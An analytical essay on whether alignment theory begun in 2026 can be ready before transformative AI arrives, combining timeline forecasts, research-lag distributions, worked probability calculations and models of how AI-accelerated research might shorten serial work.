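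The forecasters also disagree about how AI progress works. If progress comes mainly from many small improvements, AI systems may soon be able to make most of them, and each improvement will speed up the next. Ord told Wiblin that this could happen, but that progress may instead depend on rare creative ideas, which current models haven't shown they can produce. The forecasts by Ord, Erdil and the AI Impacts respondents predate METR's study.

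Averaging the medians would hide these differences and mislead anyone planning a long project. Suppose one forecaster is sure of 2027, another is sure of 2049, and you trust them equally. The average is 2038, which makes a project due in 2036 look safe, but it has a 50% chance of being nine years late.

Combining whole distributions makes more sense, provided the forecasters answered the same question. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal, and Ord thinks a mixture of the three is a reasonable estimate.

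### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord argues that nearly everyone should have a wide probability distribution over when advanced AI will arrive. Anyone with a narrow one has to assume that equally informed people are almost certainly wrong, and many of those people are very unsure themselves. In the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord examines, 2028 was the most likely year for the AI in question to arrive, yet the chance of it arriving by then was only 27%. The middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

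Ord argues that governments should prepare for transformative AI to arrive early, when society will be least ready. They can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until the events have begun. But he doesn't think everyone should plan for the earliest dates. If transformative AI comes in 2035, different companies may be leading, the technology may have changed, and ideas that are politically impossible in 2026 may be acceptable. He therefore wants the community to spread its efforts, with some people working on projects that take five years or more, such as foundational research.

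His example is a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will come first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the next. But he notes that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours work with an immediate effect.

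The same reasoning supports work on alignment theory less strongly than it supports writing books. A line of theory that begins in 2026 and takes 12 years would be ready in 2038, Ord's median, and would keep about half its value. One that takes 17 to 20 years would keep less than half. Such work could still be worth funding if the theory were valuable enough, but Ord's argument doesn't show that it would be.

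Ord's distribution also needs adjusting for the evidence since July. METR's study supports moving it earlier, but Naam's data and the redactions weigh against moving it all the way to 2027. A reasonable estimate is a 1 in 3 chance that AI beyond human correction arrives by the end of 2028, an even chance by about 2032, and a 1 in 4 chance after 2045. If adoption takes a year, the deadlines are the end of 2027, about 2031 and 2044. These figures are a judgement and assume no large deliberate slowdown.

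### Slowing AI to gain time

Governments and companies can also gain time by slowing AI development. MIRI, which put slowing development ahead of its own research, calls for an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better. Yudkowsky regards an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs as the minimum. If governments won't agree to a halt yet, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or impose a moratorium later.

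A halt like this could last 10 to 20 years, long enough for theory begun in 2026 to mature. Ord also prefers a moratorium to a pause, because development resumes by default after a pause, whereas someone has to make the case for lifting a moratorium. But he warns that computing power could build up during a moratorium and that many developers could reach a level just below the permitted limit. If the moratorium ended after ten years, they might advance faster than they would have in 2026, so theorists would have gained less than ten years.

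Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks for much less in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposes outside evaluators inside every leading company, limits on the pace of progress that companies in democratic countries would agree on, and then coordination with authoritarian states. He says this doesn't mean halting training. He thinks "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment.

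An extra year or two is 5–20% of a lag of 10 to 20 years, so it would rarely be enough for theory that starts now. It could be enough for research with a long head start. If agent foundations produced a usable result in 2030 and the deadline was 2029, one extra year would suffice. However, Amodei seems to have experiments in mind for that time, since he calls current models an almost endless source of insight. He also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. A theorist could reply that mathematical work didn't need stronger models and could have used the time.

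In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026), he wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors, with an exception for safety work. If companies developed four such models before the deadline, the waiting periods would add at most 8 to 12 months.

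Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as La Nación reports in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (2026). METR estimates that the company had gained about eleven months of extra progress in the preceding year, measured at its old rate.

One company can't gain much time for alignment research by pausing alone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic paused for longer than that, a competitor would probably build the system that alignment theory has to be ready for.

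Governments and companies have agreed on some forms of oversight, but these agreements don't limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* (2026) that OpenAI is allowing them in some form. In September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China are setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call to slow down, but President Trump opposed it, and the speed limits in Amodei's second essay are still a proposal.

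## Calculating the chance of arriving in time

The chance that theory begun in 2026 will be ready in time depends on the full distributions of both the lag and the deadline. If the lag is a typical 17 to 20 years and the deadline falls at its median, 2031, the theory will be 12 to 15 years late. But both distributions are wide, and the theory could be ready in time if the lag is fairly short and the deadline fairly late.

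### The formula

List the possible deadlines *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, in years from now, and give each a probability *p*. Then, for each deadline, work out *F*(*d*), the probability that the lag is no longer than *d* years. The chance of being in time is

P(in time) = *p*₁*F*(*d*₁) + *p*₂*F*(*d*₂) + … + *pₙF*(*dₙ*).

Ord's book example is the simplest case because the lag is fixed at five years. *F* is 0 for any deadline sooner than that and 1 for any later one, so the sum is the 80% chance that transformative AI takes longer than five years. For theory, the lag is uncertain as well as the deadline, so *F* can fall between 0 and 1, and each deadline's probability is multiplied by its own value of *F*.

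Suppose the lag is between 11 and 23 years, the range Redwine and Riddle found for software technologies, and is most likely to be 17. The simplest distribution that fits is triangular. Its probability density rises linearly from zero at 11 years to a peak at 17, then falls linearly to zero at 23. From 11 to 17 years, *F*(*d*) = (*d* − 11)²/72. From 17 to 23 years, *F*(*d*) = 1 − (23 − *d*)²/72.

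Now take four possible deadlines, 3, 8, 15 and 30 years away. No lag in the triangle is as short as 8 years, so *F*(3) and *F*(8) are both 0. *F*(15) is 16/72, or about 22%, and *F*(30) is 100%. If the four deadlines are equally likely, the chance of being in time is

0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.22 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 31%.

Someone who expects AI sooner might give the deadlines probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5%. The chance of arriving in time is then 0.15 × 0.22 + 0.05 × 1, or about 8%.

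Most of the chance comes from the 30-year deadline, which contributes 25 of the 31 percentage points in the first case and 5 of the 8 in the second. A forecaster's median is therefore a poor guide to whether new theory can be ready. Two forecasters with the same median of 2031 could reach very different answers if only one of them thought a deadline after 2045 was a real possibility.

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for alignment theory. The results hold only if the theory eventually succeeds, so they have to be multiplied by the chance that it does. The formula also treats the lag and the deadline as independent, which would be wrong if the AI progress that brought the deadline closer also made theorists faster.

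### Counting earlier work

Agent foundations research began before 2026. If we count the lag from 2013, when MIRI made this its main research, 13 years have already passed. A deadline 3 years away then allows a total lag of 16 years, and one 8 years away allows 21.

The calculation needs a correction because the field has gone thirteen years without reaching serious engineering use, so its lag must be longer than that. The triangular distribution gives shorter lags a probability of 4/72, and removing them leaves 68/72. The chance of meeting the deadline is then (25 − 4)/68, or 31%, for the 3-year deadline, (68 − 4)/68, or 94%, for the 8-year deadline, and 100% for the two later ones. The overall chance is about 81% with equal weights and about 64% with the weights that favour early deadlines.

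So a head start can turn a very poor chance into a good one, even for someone who expects AI soon. But it counts only if later work builds on the earlier work. If theorists have to discard everything since 2013, the chances go back to 31% and 8%. If they can keep only what they have done since 2020, the chances are about 52% and 23%. On a stricter count, which starts when researchers agree on what a solution has to prove, most of the field has no head start.

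The triangular distribution also overstates the benefit of the head start, because it rules out any lag above 23 years. A wider distribution, closer to the earlier estimate of the lag, puts 20% of the probability between 5 and 10 years, 60% between 10 and 30, and 20% between 30 and 50, spread evenly within each range. The table compares the two distributions. Its last row uses deadlines 1, 3, 11 and 30 years away, with probabilities of 33, 17, 25 and 25%, which roughly match the deadlines estimated earlier from current forecasts.

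| Probabilities of the deadlines | Lag of 11–23 years, new start | Lag of 11–23 years, head start | Lag of 5–50 years, new start | Lag of 5–50 years, head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 31% | 81% | 32% | 50% |
| 50, 30, 15 and 5% | 8% | 64% | 13% | 30% |
| Estimated deadlines | 25% | 58% | 26% | 38% |

The wider range barely changes new theory's chance of arriving in time unless early deadlines dominate, in which case the chance rises because a few theories now finish within 8 years. It reduces the advantage of agent foundations' head start far more. Thirteen years without a practical result suggest that agent foundations may be one of the slow theories, and the wider range allows it to be very slow. Relying on the 64% figure therefore means assuming that the lag can't exceed 23 years.

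### From a probability to a choice

Suppose a line of theory has a 10% chance of ever succeeding and, if it does, an 8% chance of being in time. Its chance of succeeding in time is about 0.8%. An experimental project that costs the same has a 20% chance of success and a 90% chance of being in time, so its chance of succeeding in time is 18%. A funder should then choose theory only if its success would be worth more than about 22 times as much as the project's. With the head start, which gives theory a 64% chance of being in time, the multiple falls to about 3.

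For the wider range of lags, the two multiples are about 14 and 6, so the head start helps by a factor of a little over two instead of nearly eight.

Whether a multiple of 22 is too high depends on what the funder thinks theory is for. In his July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said that the risk of AI coming first might reduce a five-year project's expected value by between a fifth and a half, but that this would hardly matter if its impact were otherwise 10 or 100 times larger. A multiple of 22 is within that range. Manheim thinks theory will be indispensable against superintelligence, in which case no number of experimental successes could replace it, so he could easily accept that multiple. Someone who sees theory as one useful safeguard among several probably couldn't accept it.

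The chance of success deserves as much scrutiny as the timing. If it is 1% instead of 10%, the multiples rise to about 216 without the head start and 28 with it. That drop weakens the case for funding theory more than losing the whole head start would. A funder who shares Yudkowsky's view of how hard alignment is therefore has a reason to decline that has little to do with the deadline.

Experimental work also has diminishing returns. The best project may have a 20% chance of success, but the fiftieth may have only 2%. To match the fiftieth, even new theory with an 8% chance of being ready in time needs to be worth only about twice as much. The multiple of 22 is therefore a reason to fund the best experimental work first, but it doesn't show that theory should get nothing. Theory has diminishing returns too. The table gives the chance that a whole line of work is ready in time, and one extra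 grant changes that chance much less if others would have done the work anyway.

### Working too early on the wrong problem

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group, Ord asked when people should do work that reduces existential risk. He compared the value of an hour of labour at different dates.

Ord's main argument for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

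He set several considerations against this. Correcting a mistaken strategy is more valuable when done early, because the correction helps for longer. Training and better organisation help for the rest of a career. Early recruitment can multiply the number of people available later, and he suggested that one hour of it might produce a hundred hours of work. He recommended more of this general preparation in the following decade and most research on specific risks afterwards.

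The consideration that favours early theory is what Ord calls serial depth, the need for a long chain of work in which each step depends on the last. If solving alignment needs deep and novel research like this, some of it has to start early. But Ord was less certain of this factor than of any other. He didn't know how many years ahead the work should begin, and the examples he had found in writing about business ran to a couple of years at most.

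The historical lags partly fill that gap. Lags of 10 to 30 years are much longer than Ord's business examples, although they include idle time as well as steps that had to be done in sequence. If such steps make up much of an alignment theory's lag, a theorist who waits until the danger is close enough to see clearly will start too late.

Ord was also writing when the experts he cited gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 for the leading researchers among them. With 25 to 35 years to go, waiting for better information seemed to carry little risk. By 2026 people know much more about how advanced AI is likely to be built, so work on it is less nearsighted, but far less time remains to use that knowledge. Waiting is now riskier for research with a long lag.

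Nearsightedness is a real objection to some theory from the 2010s, written when researchers couldn't know that the leading systems would be language models. Agent foundations is less vulnerable to this objection because it studies agents in general, but its results may be too abstract for engineers to apply to any actual system. The 10% chance of success in the worked example should already include the risk that the theory is about the wrong problem, so also applying Ord's factor of ten would count that risk twice.

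Ord allowed for some early research on specific problems because it could show whether a risk was credible, earn the subject academic respect and keep a young movement from becoming too abstract to survive. He valued such research mainly for its effect on later work. A funder might have supported agent foundations in 2014 on those grounds, without expecting any of its theorems to be used in an AI system. The case is weaker in 2026 because alignment is now an established field.

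### Whether early deadlines deserve extra weight

The formula weights each deadline by its probability alone, but a person's work may achieve more if AI comes in 2028 than if it comes in 2045. In this debate, leverage means how much good a given effort would do if a particular timeline turned out to be true. Multiplying each deadline's probability by the leverage at that deadline, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives weights that account for both. The weights of 50, 30, 15 and 5% could describe someone who expects AI soon, or someone with later forecasts who thinks work would do more good if AI came soon.

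*Timelines to what?* (2026) works through an example that starts with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will be made: 15% of their importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The essay triples the weight of the years before 2029, because few people are working on the problem yet and it is clearer which companies and methods matter, and divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three. After rescaling to total 100%, the weights are 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

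This adjustment sharply reduces the chance that new theory will be ready in time. If the shortest lag is 11 years, nothing begun in 2026 will be ready before 2037, so only deadlines in the last period can leave enough time. The chance of being ready is then at most 40% on Greenblatt's own weights and at most 13% on the adjusted ones. The adjustment has less effect on research with a thirteen-year head start. If the first three periods stand for deadlines about 2, 5 and 9 years away, and lags fall in the narrow range, the chance for that research drops from about 78% to 55%.

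However, the essay says that its multipliers may be totally wrong. They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal 2024 survey. The essay also uses decisions instead of a single deadline, which slightly favors theory because some important decisions may come after AI passes a dangerous threshold, if people survive and remain in control.

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, challenges the habit of favouring early dates. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It accepts that an AI takeover is probably more likely in the 2027 world, and that fewer people will have worked on preventing one. But preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. A very fast transition might let a few people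 seize power or lock in hastily chosen values, while a late one might give authoritarian states more influence.

In the note, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor each made rough guesses at four probabilities and multiplied them together: that the world avoids extreme concentration of power, avoids other catastrophes, puts people with good enough values in charge, and lets them reflect and cooperate well. Taylor's results were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. MacAskill is much more pessimistic, but both rank 2035 first, with Taylor putting it 29% above 2027 and MacAskill 54%. If that is right, and leaving aside which date is more likely, a person who could lower takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world should concentrate on 2027 only if she could lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

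Forethought thinks well-informed researchers who can start at once may well pass that test. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two, and Forethought suggests they focus on dates closer to 2035. It says openly that the numbers are weak and that the same exercise on another day might have put 2027 first.

Its advice to funders gives them a reason to continue promising existing research, but hardly any to start a completely new line. A deadline in 2035 leaves new theory only nine years, whereas a field that began in 2013 would have had 22 years by then. That gives the older field a 99% chance of being ready with the narrow range of lags and 38% with the wide one.

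A standard leverage discount also fits theory poorly. Work aimed at late deadlines seems less valuable partly because many more people will join the effort before then. The discount is reasonable for parallel work, which those people could do in your place. But people who join in 2035 can't go back and do the serial work of the previous nine years, so the discount should be smaller for a proof that has to exist before the next one can begin. Forethought similarly says that postponing all work for long timelines has a downside.

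People still disagree about whether to plan for AI arriving early or late. Daniel Kokotajlo raised the question in 2020, in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, and thought some of the considerations roughly cancelled out. One consideration in favour of early dates was that people worried about AI already worked inside the projects likely to build it, while a later project might belong to a less sympathetic company or a government. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, finds the reasons for early dates slightly stronger, and tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date by which one thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving.

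Delaney also shows how concern about catastrophe can support opposite plans. If you think disaster is unlikely overall, most of the danger may lie in unusually early arrivals, so it makes sense to prepare for those. If you think disaster is very likely, the worlds that survive may mostly be ones where AI came late, and you might do more good by improving the odds there. A deep pessimist therefore has some reason to support slow theory, provided the theory has a real chance of succeeding given enough time.

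### Theory as a bet on a late deadline

Agent foundations research can be a sensible bet even for someone who expects it to fail. Ryan Kidd reasoned this way when he gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, an organisation that supports basic research on AI safety. He wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024) that some of this research has a low chance of succeeding but might be critical in bad scenarios, or if AGI arrived later than he expected. He didn't want everyone to make the same bet, and praised the mixture at MATS, a research training programme where about half the technical work was basic and half applied.

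In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues that people trying to reduce existential risk put too much emphasis on plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he wants some of them to work on what would save humanity if AGI took 20 or 50 years, in addition to the work aimed at the next ten. In the worked example, nearly all the value of new theory comes from cases where AGI takes that long.

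One reader of Ord's 2026 essay on broad timelines objected that work aimed at early AI usually remains useful if AI comes late, but that the reverse is less true. A team that learns to detect deception in current models will have skills and tools to build on in 2040, but a half-finished theory may be no help in 2028. This is a good argument for most people to work on early AI, but a weaker one for the remaining few to join them, because experience with current models can't replace a mathematical result that nobody has started on.

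Ord argues that the community should cover every plausible period while each person specialises. Someone with access to an AI company should use it now, and someone with a rare talent for slow foundational work shouldn't abandon it because AI might come first. He adds that regretting years of work that became obsolete doesn't make the decision to start it a mistake. But this doesn't settle how much of the community's effort each period should get. If new theory has an 8% chance of being ready in time, a small share of that effort is easier to defend than a large one, unless the people involved would achieve little elsewhere.

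### Waiting until there is a pause

A funder who thinks theory will help only if AI comes late could wait to fund it. If governments agree to halt AI development, theorists will have ten or twenty years, and they can begin then. Until a halt is secure, the money can go to work that helps if AI comes soon. Delaney gives a general reason to put short-term work first. Evidence about the pace of AI keeps arriving, and it is easier to switch from short-term plans to long-term ones than the reverse, because a late deadline leaves time to make a new plan.

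The reply, which Delaney also gives, is that serial work can't be rushed at the end. How much a later start lowers the chance of being ready depends on the length of the pause. Suppose a pause begins in 2030 and moves the deadline to 2045. With the narrow range of lags, theory begun in 2026 would have a 78% chance of being ready, but theory begun in 2030 would have only a 22% chance. If the pause ended in 2040, theory begun in 2026 would have a 13% chance, and theory begun in 2030 would not have enough time. If it lasted until 2050, the chances would be 100% and 88%, so the later start would make little difference.

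With the wider range of lags, starting four years later lowers the chance of meeting the 2045 deadline only from 47% to 35%. The delay matters less when the lag could be anywhere from 5 to 50 years.

The pause may also never happen. If a pause until 2045 has a 10% chance, starting in 2026 instead of 2030 adds about 1 to 6 percentage points to the overall chance of being ready in time. That gain is modest for four years of funding, but large relative to a starting figure of 8%. A funder who finds it too small might prefer to spend the money on making a pause more likely. Another reader of Ord's essay favoured this option, arguing that solving alignment in time becomes less likely as AI gets nearer, which strengthens the case for work that gains time.

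Waiting seems to do less harm to agent foundations than to a new theory, because agent foundations already has a head start. If the field could stop in 2026 and resume in 2030 exactly where it left off, a pause until 2045 would still give it plenty of time on the narrow range. In practice, it would lose some of its head start, because researchers would find other jobs and much of what they know about which approaches fail is not written down. Keeping a small group at work through the uncertain years would preserve most of the head start at a fraction of the cost of a full programme.

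Such a group might be useful even without a pause. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that partial progress made in the last years, or even months, before AI takes over research can help people direct the AI systems that continue that work.

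## How far more or faster researchers can shorten the lag

The calculation so far assumes that theorists work at their past pace. Progress might be faster if the field were much larger or if AI did much of the research. How much faster depends on how many steps researchers have to take one after another.

### Soares's model of serial time

In 2022 Nate Soares used invented numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into pieces that take one person five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thought a more realistic case was 1,800 people over ten years, with one in ten doing the job correctly half the time, which also comes to 900 useful person-years. The other 100 person-years form four chains of 25 years each. These can run in parallel, but no number of people can finish one in under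 25 years.

If AGI is 26 years away, the chains are complete with a year to spare. Suppose a research project brought AGI two years closer but also completed all 900 person-years of the parallel work, which is 90% of the whole job. AGI would then arrive after 24 years, with a year left on every chain, and alignment would remain unsolved. Soares was arguing against a common defence of research that makes AI more capable, which is that it helps alignment even more.

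One reader asked whether building AGI has a serial part too. If it does, researchers who do only the parallel part of alignment and AGI work barely bring AGI closer, so they take little time away from the serial part of alignment. The reader suspected that Soares thought AGI needed few or no further serial steps.

Soares called this a toy model and said his real picture was more complicated. The toy model's result depends entirely on the length of the longest chain. If the chains took 10 years instead of 25, losing two of the 26 years would do no harm.

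### Why theory may be the serial part

Soares considered the study of existing AI systems among the easiest work to do in parallel. Given good tools for looking inside a neural network, many researchers could each examine a different part of it. He considered work that depends on having the right concepts for minds and goals among the hardest to divide this way.

He argued from history that technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts. One generation builds mathematical tools on those concepts, and the next learns the tools while still young enough to see the problem afresh and replace the concepts. He saw this pattern in mathematical analysis and quantum physics, among other fields. If alignment needs three such rounds, he argued, five years won't be enough even for a large and prestigious field, and 25 years would be fast.

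Some of the delay in this account comes from waiting for a new generation to grow up. AI might shorten that part, since a new model can learn a field's literature in one training run. But it would learn from texts written with the old concepts, and might rely on those concepts as much as the people who wrote the texts.

Serial and parallel work are also harder to separate than they are in the model. Somebody has to find a way to interpret language models before a thousand people can do it in parallel. Another reader pointed out that people can prioritize serial work only if they know which work is serial, and they may learn this from parallel research. For instance, an experiment might show that a 25-year chain of research was addressing a question that didn't need an answer.

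In 2023 Soares added that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that four times as many highly skilled people would not finish the job in a quarter of the time. He observed that when someone talented enough to set a direction joins the field, that person usually starts a new line of research rather than speeding up an existing one.

This is a fair description of agent foundations, but newcomers can still help by testing different approaches at the same time. Suppose there are ten possible approaches, only one works, and each takes three years to test. A single team that tries them in random order will need 16.5 years on average to find the right one, while ten teams that each test a different approach will need three. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which asks when a crash programme could build AGI, similarly says that large resources help more when there are several candidate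 approaches to try at once than when people have to solve known sub-problems in sequence. So extra theorists could shorten the search for a good approach if they pursue different ones, but they would not shorten the steps needed to develop it once found.

### Sudden conceptual progress

A reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update argued that conceptual progress can come suddenly, citing Einstein, Isaac Newton's "year of wonders" and Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. If so, what looks like a 25-year chain may not really be one.

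But each case built on a great deal of earlier work. When Einstein published special relativity in 1905, James Clerk Maxwell's equations for light were about forty years old, and the best-known experiment that failed to detect the ether, the medium supposed to carry light, was eighteen years old. The same reader noted in MIRI's comment thread that Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had many of the key ideas. According to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Lorentz's theory and Einstein's at first explained the known data about equally well. Einstein recalled that at sixteen, ten years before the paper, he had puzzled over what it would be like to chase a beam of light. General relativity took him from 1907 to 1915, and he used geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s.

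Newton made his first major advances on gravity and calculus in 1665 and 1666, building on Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's work on falling bodies, but he didn't publish his theory of gravity until 1687. Darwin thought of natural selection in 1838, after collecting evidence on a five-year voyage, and published the *Origin* 21 years later. By then Alfred Russel Wallace had arrived at the same idea, just as Gottfried Leibniz had independently invented calculus. When two people make the same discovery within a few years, the knowledge they shared probably affected the timing more than either person's insight did.

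These cases suggest that a sudden insight is usually the last step in a long series, but they don't show how many steps alignment theory has left. A physicist in 1904 had precise equations that a new theory had to agree with, and would still have had trouble saying how close special relativity was. An alignment theorist in 2026 has no such equations and may be no better able to tell how close a breakthrough is.

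The history of relativity gives another reason for hope. The reader blamed decades of fruitless searching for the ether on the shared assumption that absolute rest exists. A historical lag therefore includes time that better concepts would have saved, and it can be much longer than the shortest possible chain of steps. He wanted more people to work on alignment from different starting assumptions, and extra researchers help most when they work this way.

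### More workers and faster workers

AI could add researchers or make each one faster, but greater speed would shorten serial work far more than extra researchers would. In Soares's model, a million AI researchers working at human speed could finish the parallel part in five years, but the serial chains would still take 25. If the researchers worked ten times as fast, the chains would take 2.5 years and each parallel piece six months.

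Many economic models of AI research blur this difference. They multiply the number of researchers by their speed and let the total grow without limit, with an allowance for duplicated work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this allowance the stepping-on-toes effect. Economists usually write it as an exponent, λ, on the number of researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets λ at ¾, so a hundred times as many researchers make research about 32 times as fast.

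With that figure and a fast-growing population of AI researchers, the paper calculates that one decade could bring more than 300 years of ordinary technological progress. A 17-year lag shortened by a factor of 32 would last just over six months. On Soares's view, the same hundredfold increase would not shorten a chain at all. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows for an outcome between these two, in which AI systems take the easily divided tasks first and each further increase in their numbers helps less.

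*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that some computing problems must be solved in sequential steps, which no amount of parallel computing can replace. The paper is about computation within machines, so it is little evidence of how research fields develop. But if some mathematical reasoning also requires sequential steps, adding chips won't make a single AI system finish it sooner.

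Even a fast AI theorist may have to wait for people to understand its results. *The Plan − 2025 Update*, which describes a research programme on the mathematics of abstraction, includes handing some tasks to AI if timelines are short. But it predicts that human understanding will still be the main bottleneck, partly because people must tell real progress from plausible rubbish. If a chain of research has fifty steps and a person needs a month to understand each result before choosing the next step, that alone takes more than four years.

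### What Amdahl's law implies

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described in 1967 how a slow part limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a job takes *L* years and a share *p* of that time goes *s* times faster, the new total is

*L* × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

The software technologies Redwine and Riddle studied had an average lag of 17 years. If AI made 60% of the work ten times faster, that part would shrink from 10.2 years to about one, but the other 40% would still take 6.8 years, for a total of 7.8 years. If AI made 90% of the work ten times faster, the total would be 3.2 years. Making the accelerated part instantaneous would only reduce these totals to 6.8 and 1.7 years, so beyond a certain speed, widening the range of work AI can do helps more than further speedup.

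The table applies the same proportions to the two earlier ranges of lags, for a line of theory that starts in 2026 and eventually succeeds. It uses the earlier estimated deadlines of 1, 3, 11 and 30 years. The shares and the factor of ten are illustrative, since nobody has measured either for a whole line of alignment theory.

| Share of the work that goes ten times faster | A 17-year lag becomes | Chance of being in time, lag of 11–23 years | Chance of being in time, lag of 5–50 years |
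|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 years | 25% | 26% |
| 60% | 7.8 years | 50% | 41% |
| 90% | 3.2 years | 55% | 57% |

On the narrow range, accelerating 60% of the work doubles the chance that theory is ready in time, because it would then be ready for a deadline 11 years away. Accelerating 90% instead of 60% adds only five percentage points. Most of the remaining risk comes from the deadline one year away, which is too soon even with the faster work.

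These figures assume that the full speed-up is available from the first day. If it comes three years late, a 17-year lag shrinks to 9.4 years in the first case and 5.7 in the second, provided the remaining work has the same mix of fast and slow parts.

Amdahl's law also assumes that fast work can never replace slow work, which may be too strict. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones lets the degree of substitution vary. In his model, the gain from AI depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Where bottlenecks are weak, a large amount of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. For example, a theorist with few good ideas might manage with more computer searches for counterexamples. But *The Plan − 2025 Update* says that brute-force search rarely works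 well until a theory has narrowed down where to look.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the case where some tasks still need a human and so remain a bottleneck. Research capacity then has a ceiling that no amount of computing power can raise. More efficient AI brings research closer to the ceiling, and more capable AI raises it by taking over tasks that only people could do before. A funder who hopes AI will get alignment theory ready in time should therefore care more about whether any AI mathematician can find a good definition than about how many of them a data centre can run.

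Theory is easier to accelerate than experimental work in one respect, because it needs very little computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that research output tends to rise less than people's productivity at the tasks AI helps with, because labour is only part of research. AI researchers, for example, also need computing power for experiments. When mathematicians think faster, progress should speed up more nearly in proportion, at least until engineers start building and testing the result.

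One participant in a debate about forecasts of AI research suggested that the slow step could even be the one that AI does best. Suppose one task takes people 100 years and another 199 tasks take a year each. AI that is half as good as people at the short tasks but a hundred times better at the long one could finish everything in about two years, if the tasks ran in parallel. The reply in *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* was that the slowest step still limits a complex process, although excellent choices about which experiments to run can partly compensate. Another participant doubted that AI research has any single task so long and so serial. If Soares is right, alignment theory does have such tasks. AI that was especially good at forming concepts would then shorten the lag more than Amdahl's law with a 60% share suggests, but AI that only proved theorems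 faster would not.

### Trammell's limits on parallel research

Soares treats work as either parallel or serial, but how far people can divide a problem also depends on their tools. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, includes this dependence on tools in a model of research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). The model starts from the fact that two factories can make twice as many robots as one, but two teams that write the same paper have produced only one paper. Extra researchers help only if they can do different things at the same time and then combine the results.

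He uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever makes this possible, such as the software that lets Anthropic's AI agents work as a team. In his model, effective research effort equals the number of researchers available or the number that parallelization technology can keep usefully busy, whichever is smaller. Research therefore has a maximum speed at any given time. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

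What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast this technology improves.

1. If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, progress accelerates as the usual models predict.
2. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but more slowly.
3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

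Trammell doesn't claim to know which case is right. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, and that AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people. Copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share their notes without years of training. He expects this to bring a large one-off gain. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

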